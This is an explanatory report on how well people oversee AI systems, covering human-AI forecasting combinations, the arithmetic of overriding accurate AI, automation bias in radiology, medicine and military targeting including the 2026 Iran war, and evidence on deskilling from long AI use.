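Forecasters predict events whose outcomes nobody can look up yet. They can combine a human's prediction with a machine's by averaging the two, without asking the human to review anything. Whether averaging helps depends on how accurate the human and the machine each are and how correlated their errors are.

Suppose that neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low, that the AI's average squared error is 1.00, and that the human's is 1.44. If their errors are unrelated, averaging their forecasts gives a squared error of (1.00 + 1.44) / 4 = 0.61, well below the AI's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the figure rises to 1.15, and the human has made the forecast worse. This explains why a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*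 (2026), a survey of the field, observes. For the same reason, it matters that a person's thinking has not already come to follow the AI's.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the AI system of that name was slightly less accurate than the consensus of prediction markets, where people bet on events, but that the two combined were more accurate than the consensus alone. This is synergy by the definition above, though some of the traders may have been using AI themselves.

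In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), combining human and model forecasts did not beat the best model alone. Language models, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final outcome, and the best human's had 0.45. Nobody in this test worked with the AI, so it shows only that a plain combination may not help when one side is much less accurate. In the example above, if the human's squared error were 9.00, a simple average would have two and a half times the AI's squared error. Giving the human only a tenth of the weight would still reduce the error slightly, from 1.00 to 0.90, provided the human's and AI's errors were unrelated.

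People usually forecast better when they work with an AI. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) found that language-model assistants made human forecasters more accurate. It also describes SAGE, an earlier system that combined human and statistical forecasts and beat its human-only baseline. Neither result shows whether the person improved on the machine's own forecasts.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, measured all three in a small pilot. Participants forecast real events from a prediction market, some with one of four language models and some without. Ming scored the forecasts by Brier error, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and answering "50%" to everything scores 25.

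| Forecasters | Brier error × 100 |
|---|---|
| AI alone, average of four models | 5.5 |
| Humans alone (35 people) | 14.7 |
| With AI, mostly adopting its answer (24 people) | 10.4 |
| With AI, using it to check a guess they already had (9 people) | 31.7 |
| With AI, reasoning back and forth with it (9 people) | 3.8 |

The nine people who used the AI to check their own guess did worse than they would have by admitting they had no idea. According to Ming, they used the model to support their reasoning when they could have used it to challenge that reasoning. The nine who reasoned with the AI did better than any of the four models alone. They also scored higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking.

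These nine are the best evidence in the forecasting studies for the kind of coupling Licklider hoped for, but the sample is small. Ming sorted people into styles after watching how they worked, so the style may not have caused the accuracy, because people who were already better forecasters may have chosen to work that way. The group's advantage over the average of the AI models was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Ming calls the findings preliminary and is planning a larger trial.

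Meanwhile AI forecasters have been catching up with the best humans. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals', where zero means that they are level:

| Season | Bots relative to professionals |
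|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was so small that it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. On another test, ForecastBench, AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). However, the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

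Neither comparison includes a mixed team, although combining human and AI forecasts should help most when the two are equally accurate. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts helps unless their errors are identical. As the AI becomes more accurate than the human, the best weight for the human forecast falls towards zero. Even when averaging helps, it gives the person very little control. Her forecast is one number in an average, and she can contribute it without seeing the AI's prediction or being able to stop anyone from acting on that prediction.

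### When overriding the AI makes things worse

An overseer does see the AI's answer and may change it. Whether her changes help depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it errs in a share e of cases, and she corrects a share h of its errors and spoils a share f of its correct answers. The team's accuracy then differs from the AI's by

e·h − (1−e)·f

where e·h is what she gains and (1−e)·f is what she loses. Let her correct half of the errors (h = 0.5) and spoil one correct answer in twenty (f = 0.05). Over 1,000 cases, this happens:

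| AI's error rate | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | +6 points |
| 9% | 45 | about 45 | about 0 |
| 1% | 5 | about 50 | about −4.5 points |

She is equally skilled and careful in every row. Only the AI changes, but her effect on the results goes from helpful to harmful. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel", because a person who reviews a much better decision-maker has few chances to improve the result and many to damage it.

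The same formula gives minimum rates of correcting and spoiling the AI's answers in the hotel and bird experiment, where the AI was wrong 27% of the time. Accuracy on the birds rose by 17 points, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors (0.17 / 0.27), and more if they spoiled any correct answers. Accuracy on the reviews fell by 4 points, so they must have spoiled at least 5.5% of the correct answers (0.04 / 0.73), and more if they corrected any errors.

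The overseer in the table may override the AI too often. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and she corrects half of its errors, she still improves accuracy as long as she changes fewer than about one in 200 of its correct answers to wrong ones. She could do this by overriding only on strong evidence, as the oracle did when it rarely chose the weaker partner. But she would then probably miss more errors too, so h would fall along with f.

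A more important reply is that accuracy is not the purpose of oversight. The calculation treats a corrected error and a spoiled answer as equally important, and often they are not. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions and gets 1% of them wrong. The pharmacist who reviews them stops five dangerous doses and needlessly sends back about fifty good prescriptions. If a dangerous dose can kill someone and a returned prescription only requires a phone call, most people would want her to stay. In this case, her review is worthwhile if a caught error matters at least about ten times as much as a spoiled answer (0.0495 / 0.005 = 9.9). Vaccaro and colleagues similarly allow that augmentation can be the right measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

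This reply weakens as the AI improves, because the required ratio rises. At an error rate of 0.1%, a caught error has to matter about a hundred times as much as a correct decision wrongly overturned. Even the ten-to-one ratio is hard to justify in some jobs, where the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad. For example, an official who overturns a correct decision to grant asylum may do as much harm as one who lets a wrong refusal stand.

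The AI's error rate may also jump without warning. Suppose it is 1% on 99 days and 50% on the hundredth, when something has broken. The overseer adds 22.5 points on that day, far too little to make up for losing about 4.5 points on each of the others. Having her there is worthwhile if the failure would have been a disaster, or if she can still recognise that something is wrong and has the authority to shut the system down before it does more damage.

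A team's accuracy doesn't measure how well the human catches the AI's errors. If an AI is right 80% of the time, an overseer who corrects half of its errors but makes 5% of its correct answers wrong raises accuracy to 86%. So does one who corrects 30% of its errors and leaves every correct answer alone, although the first overseer is more likely to catch the next error.

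## Do AI-assisted analysts and clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes antibiotics because the AI reported pneumonia on a healthy patient's X-ray. She makes an error of omission when she overlooks something because the AI didn't flag it, such as a tumour she would have found on her own.

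People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, even when they have good evidence that the AI is reliable. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

Errors of omission are harder to stage in an experiment, and most recent studies leave them out. The classic test is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), in which students carried out a simulated flight task. All of them had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had a computer that usually told them when a gauge needed attention. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time.

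### How the errors come about

One cause is anchoring. People's own estimates tend to move towards a figure or diagnosis they see first. If an analyst reads "probable missile launcher" before she looks at the photograph, she will check whether it could show a launcher, and may mistake a lorry with a long load for one.

A reviewer with forty other cases will tend to pay the most attention to the ones no machine has checked. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people were more likely to miss mistakes by automation that was constantly very accurate than by automation whose accuracy varied. This complacency suggests that an overseer who corrects half of an AI's errors now will correct a smaller share as they become rarer.

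A language model can write a clear and detailed explanation even when it is wrong, so clarity is weaker evidence of knowledge than it would be from a colleague. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, which gives readers little reason for suspicion. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, expect people to give up their own judgement most readily when an answer is fluent and confident. But they didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, so their experiments can't show how much the style contributes.

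### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
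|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would find almost no difference between beginners and veterans. Veterans did better when the AI was wrong, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Some of these mistakes would have been harmless, because a rating that was off by one category counted as wrong. But a real product would probably be wrong less often than the AI in the study, which was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and radiologists who had seen it succeed for months might check it less than those in the study did.

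Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% overall, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. The errors misled doctors despite the course, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

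Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. GPT-4 may have outscored the doctors who used it partly because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for it, while the doctors wrote their own.

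A second trial by the same group had better results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so they weren't simply copying answers to save time. But the model's advice contained no planted errors in either trial, so a doctor could have scored well by agreeing with a model that was usually right.

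### Counting the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined in more detail how experts combine an AI's evidence with their own. The researchers had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate how likely each patient was to have certain conditions. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray. At other times they also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by comparing the radiologists' estimates with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

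The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate. They did become more accurate when they could see the clinical history, which the AI was not given.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. AI assistance improved radiologists' assessments when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened them when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also improved the assessments of radiologists who were unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident that the patient did not have the condition.

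To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. Their model, written in odds, is

final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the AI's estimate if the patient has the condition, divided by the probability of getting it if she doesn't. An ideal reasoner would set both b, the weight on the AI's estimate, and d, the weight on the radiologist's own opinion, to 1, and would use a likelihood ratio that covers only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The values that best fit the real radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion. They also treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

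The second mistake can make a radiologist more confident when the AI's estimate should probably make her less so. Suppose that one patient in ten has a condition, and that a shadow on the X-ray makes the radiologist 60% sure a patient has it, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI, which is more accurate than most radiologists, gives an estimate of 30%. That estimate already takes the shadow into account, so it should probably lower hers. But 30% is higher than the 10% she would expect for a random patient, so on its own it counts as evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. In the model, she multiplies 3.9^0.26 by 1.5^0.88, which gives odds of about 2 to 1, and ends up 67% sure.

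If she had given the AI full weight and still treated its estimate as separate evidence, she would have ended up 85% sure, so in this case her reluctance to trust the AI limited the damage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist whose only mistake is underweighting the AI is never worse off for seeing its estimate, though she misses some of the benefit. A radiologist who counts the same evidence twice can end up worse off than if she had worked alone. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire unless they also learn how much its evidence overlaps with theirs.

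The radiologists formed their own opinions, but their errors were still related to the AI's because both relied on the same image. The intensive-care clinician's problem was different because her sense of danger had come to follow her warning system.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist with AI assistance. That may be the best way to balance accuracy against cost, but it leaves nobody to catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it handles alone. The conclusion depends on how these radiologists used one academic AI system that reads only images, and about 48% of them improved with its help.

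### Cognitive surrender

The radiologists clung to their own opinions, but Shaw and Nave found that people without special expertise did the opposite, adopting an AI's answers with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender and distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking the problem through.

Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants with access to an AI could ask it anything. Hidden instructions made the AI answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others. The first experiment, with 359 people, had these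 results:

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 46% |
| AI available and right | 71% |
| AI available and wrong | 32% |

People consulted the AI on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates how many people the AI misled. The AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and those without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so some of the people who "followed" the AI would have made the same mistake by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. It includes puzzles on which people didn't consult the AI, so the loss where they did was probably about twice as large.

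Participants with the AI were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Their confidence was not noticeably lower when the AI had given them more wrong answers. This matters for oversight because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

These people could have checked the AI's answer, since anyone can test "10 cents" in a few seconds by adding up the prices. But Shaw and Nave recorded only participants' answers, not their reasoning. Some participants may have considered the AI's explanation and found it convincing, which is a mistake but not exactly cognitive surrender. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described the experiments as a clean demonstration, not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

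### Soldiers and security analysts

In military work, people can die when operators wrongly reject an automated system's output or wrongly trust it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute those accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

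Horowitz and Kahn studied whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, each giving them seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, most received a suggestion, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly chose whether the suggestion was right.

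People with the least background in AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

The curve counts every change of answer, whether the suggestion was right or wrong, so it does not show that the most knowledgeable people caught more errors. The fall to 16% could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. The top of the scale also represents very few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

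Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they separated right suggestions from wrong ones. They estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8% of the time and civilians 18%. Cadets also showed two signs of sensible reliance. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

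Training may not explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. In practice rounds with two possible answers, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, little better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a tested AI. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they say they cannot prove what caused it.

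They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make underuse the far more common mistake. That figure is probably much too high. The number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (for the cadets, 516 trials against about 524 rounds, calculated as 236 × 5 × 4/9), so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who were right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

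Better evidence of underuse comes from serving soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They were strongly averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike might cause high collateral damage, but less so when the system explained its recommendations. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), contrasts these results with widespread fears of automation bias. Similarly, participants in simulations of lethal-force decisions described by the Australian Army Research Centre did not always consider the AI's data.

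These findings count against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But "aversion" may be the wrong word for some of what the Israeli personnel did. An officer can be right to refuse a recommended strike that might kill many civilians, even if the AI has identified the target correctly. A simulation also leaves out wartime pressures, such as a commander who wants more targets by the evening.

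### AI-supported targeting in the war on Iran

A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) distinguishes two effects of targeting systems. They influence how people respond to each recommendation, and they increase how many targets an army can find and attack in a given time. The experiments above concern the first effect. The second can cause even a careful reviewer to miss mistakes by giving her too much to review.

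The United States used the Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, in the US–Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), it helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Kahn and colleagues note that, before 2026, 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

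The number of people who reviewed targets in Iran is not public. The table shows how much time each reviewer would have per target if everyone worked one eight-hour shift in the 24 hours and spent all of it reviewing targets.

| Reviewers in total | Time per target, one reviewer each | Time per target, two reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 20 | about 10 minutes | about 5 minutes |
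| 100 | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 500 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 2,000 | 16 hours | 8 hours |

Twenty reviewers would each have enough time to read a short file, but probably not to look for new photographs or question the person who wrote it. Several hundred could each investigate properly. A single commander who insisted on approving every strike would have at most 86 seconds per strike, however large the staff.

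These figures could be too pessimistic. Planners may have chosen and reviewed many of the targets in the weeks before the war, in which case the speed of the strikes is little evidence of how carefully anyone checked the targets. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds for each target from Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza, were probably incorrect. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were prepared to accept, which would mean that the important decision came before anyone reviewed individual targets.

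One of the American strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

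Maven was reportedly running Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If a human did make the final decision, that person had the authority to stop the strike but may not have known enough to see a reason to.

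The three alleged causes would be different failures of oversight. If the intelligence was out of date, the reviewers may have lacked the evidence they needed to find the error, because a file that describes a building's former use can look consistent however long they study it. If officers ignored warnings, somebody had noticed the danger, and those who could have acted did not. Only over-reliance on AI would be automation bias in the usual sense. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed, or whether the AI contributed at all.

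### What separates good checking from poor checking

Expertise helps, as the mammography experiment showed, but Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses of their radiologists in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI. Radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, because a person deciding whether to overrule an AI has to judge her own chance of being right as well as the AI's. The people in all these studies learned their skills largely before they used AI, and long use might weaken those skills.

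People need time to check an AI's answers, but they don't necessarily use it. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that automation bias is most dangerous when the person is under time pressure, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others as long as they liked. Among people working without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. But people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% with no limit. Most of those with unlimited time apparently didn't use it to check. A targeting staff of 500 would likewise have the chance to find errors, but its size wouldn't guarantee that anyone looked for them.

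Evidence on accountability is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and it made no significant difference. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still accepted most of the wrong ones.

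Feedback may explain the difference between the two experiments, though Shaw and Nave always combined it with payment, so they could not test it separately. Feedback is often missing outside the laboratory. A radiologist may never hear what happened to the patient, and an officer who rejects a strike may never find out whether the target was real. Accountability can also mean having to justify a decision. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

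None of this helps if the person can't see the evidence of the error. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, because in the harder ones an essential part of the aircraft was hidden and nobody could have checked the AI's answer by looking. The cadets' good results therefore apply only when the overseer can see what she needs. Access to raw evidence also helps more when it includes information the AI has not used. The radiologists who received the patient's history did better on average, but those who received a second reading of the same X-ray did not.

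## Does long use of AI weaken the skills that checking requires?

Most experiments on automation bias last no more than a few hours, but someone who works with AI for years could become a worse checker in three ways. An expert's skill may fade from lack of practice. A beginner may never acquire the skill, because the AI does the work that would have taught it. Or a person may keep the skill but stop using it, out of habit or because checking no longer seems worth the effort.

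Researchers often use "deskilling" to describe inattention, the loss of a skill, and the failure to learn it in the first place, but these are not equally serious. If a hospital switched off its AI for a month, doctors who had merely stopped looking carefully might recover within days. Doctors whose skill had faded would need more practice, and those who had never learned to read a scan unaided would have to learn from the beginning. All three groups could get the same low score on a single test without AI.

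### Doctors who return to working without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics used it only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards. The comparison covers 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors with an average of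 nearly 28 years' experience. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any extra misses were mostly among less dangerous growths.

At the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although this kind of AI usually raises the rate in trials. Perhaps the doctors had become worse at all their examinations and the AI made up only part of the loss, but a change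 in patients or workload would produce the same pattern.

Even if the AI caused the whole fall, fading skill would be an odd explanation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They say this to rule out other gradual changes, but it also makes a rapid loss of skill through AI unlikely. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI, which would mean that they still had the skill but weren't fully using it.

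Larger studies have not found a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
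|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. A modest loss is still possible, since the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors gained an average of 17 months' practice between the first and last phases, so the lack of significant change could mean that they learned more slowly than they would have without AI.

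Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people stop using AI. That recovery would do little to help oversight, because a person who oversees an AI is still working with it.

However, a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), found that detection in rooms without AI did not fall over three years, even while AI remained in use in other rooms. The study analysed 4,712 examinations at one centre. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part, and those who had found the most adenomas at the start continued to improve without AI. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide a small loss of skill. But the claim that AI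 quickly makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy depends on the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling in any other study.

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. The study did not follow the same pilots over time, so it can't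 prove that their skills had declined. But if reasoning fades before manual skill does, that is a concern for oversight, which depends mainly on reasoning.

### Beginners who learn with AI

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when an AI does the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which 52 programmers worked on two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

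The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about two-thirds. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, where people had to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin call this skill crucial for noticing when AI-written code is wrong.

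They also watched recordings of people using the AI and sorted them by how they worked:

| What people did with the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
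| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny, and better programmers may have chosen better methods. Still, the four people in the last row used the AI actively. They sent it between 5 and 15 requests and took longer than anyone else, yet they learned the least. They had left the search for errors to the AI, and that is the skill an overseer most needs to practise. Buterin and others recommend frequent interaction with an AI as a way to keep people in control, but it may do little for people's skills if they don't check for errors themselves.

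A quiz taken right after an hour's work is weak evidence of what these programmers would know after a year, but longer studies of students suggest a similar effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) also thought they learned less deeply when they used AI, and one expected never to become as good as someone who had learned to program without it.

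There is some evidence that training with AI can instead strengthen skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. But the AI used in colonoscopy may also be better for learning than a chatbot that writes code, because it points to a growth the trainee has overlooked and she then has to look at it and decide what it is.

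### Giving up sooner

People may also stop using skills they still have. In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Liu and colleagues tested whether people try less hard after an AI has helped them. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI that gave the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone, with no penalty for wrong answers. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the others.

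That comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, and someone with an AI could solve enough of them without being able to do fractions. They removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, which probably left more weak participants in the AI group. In a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, they tested everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

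The loss in the second experiment was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, far more than the group that never had it. An unused AI could not have improved their scores, so the more determined people had probably chosen not to use it. The six-point gap between the groups with and without AI is the more reliable estimate because access to the AI was random. It is a small effect after about 15 minutes, and part of it may come from missed practice, since the people without AI had worked through 11 more problems by themselves.

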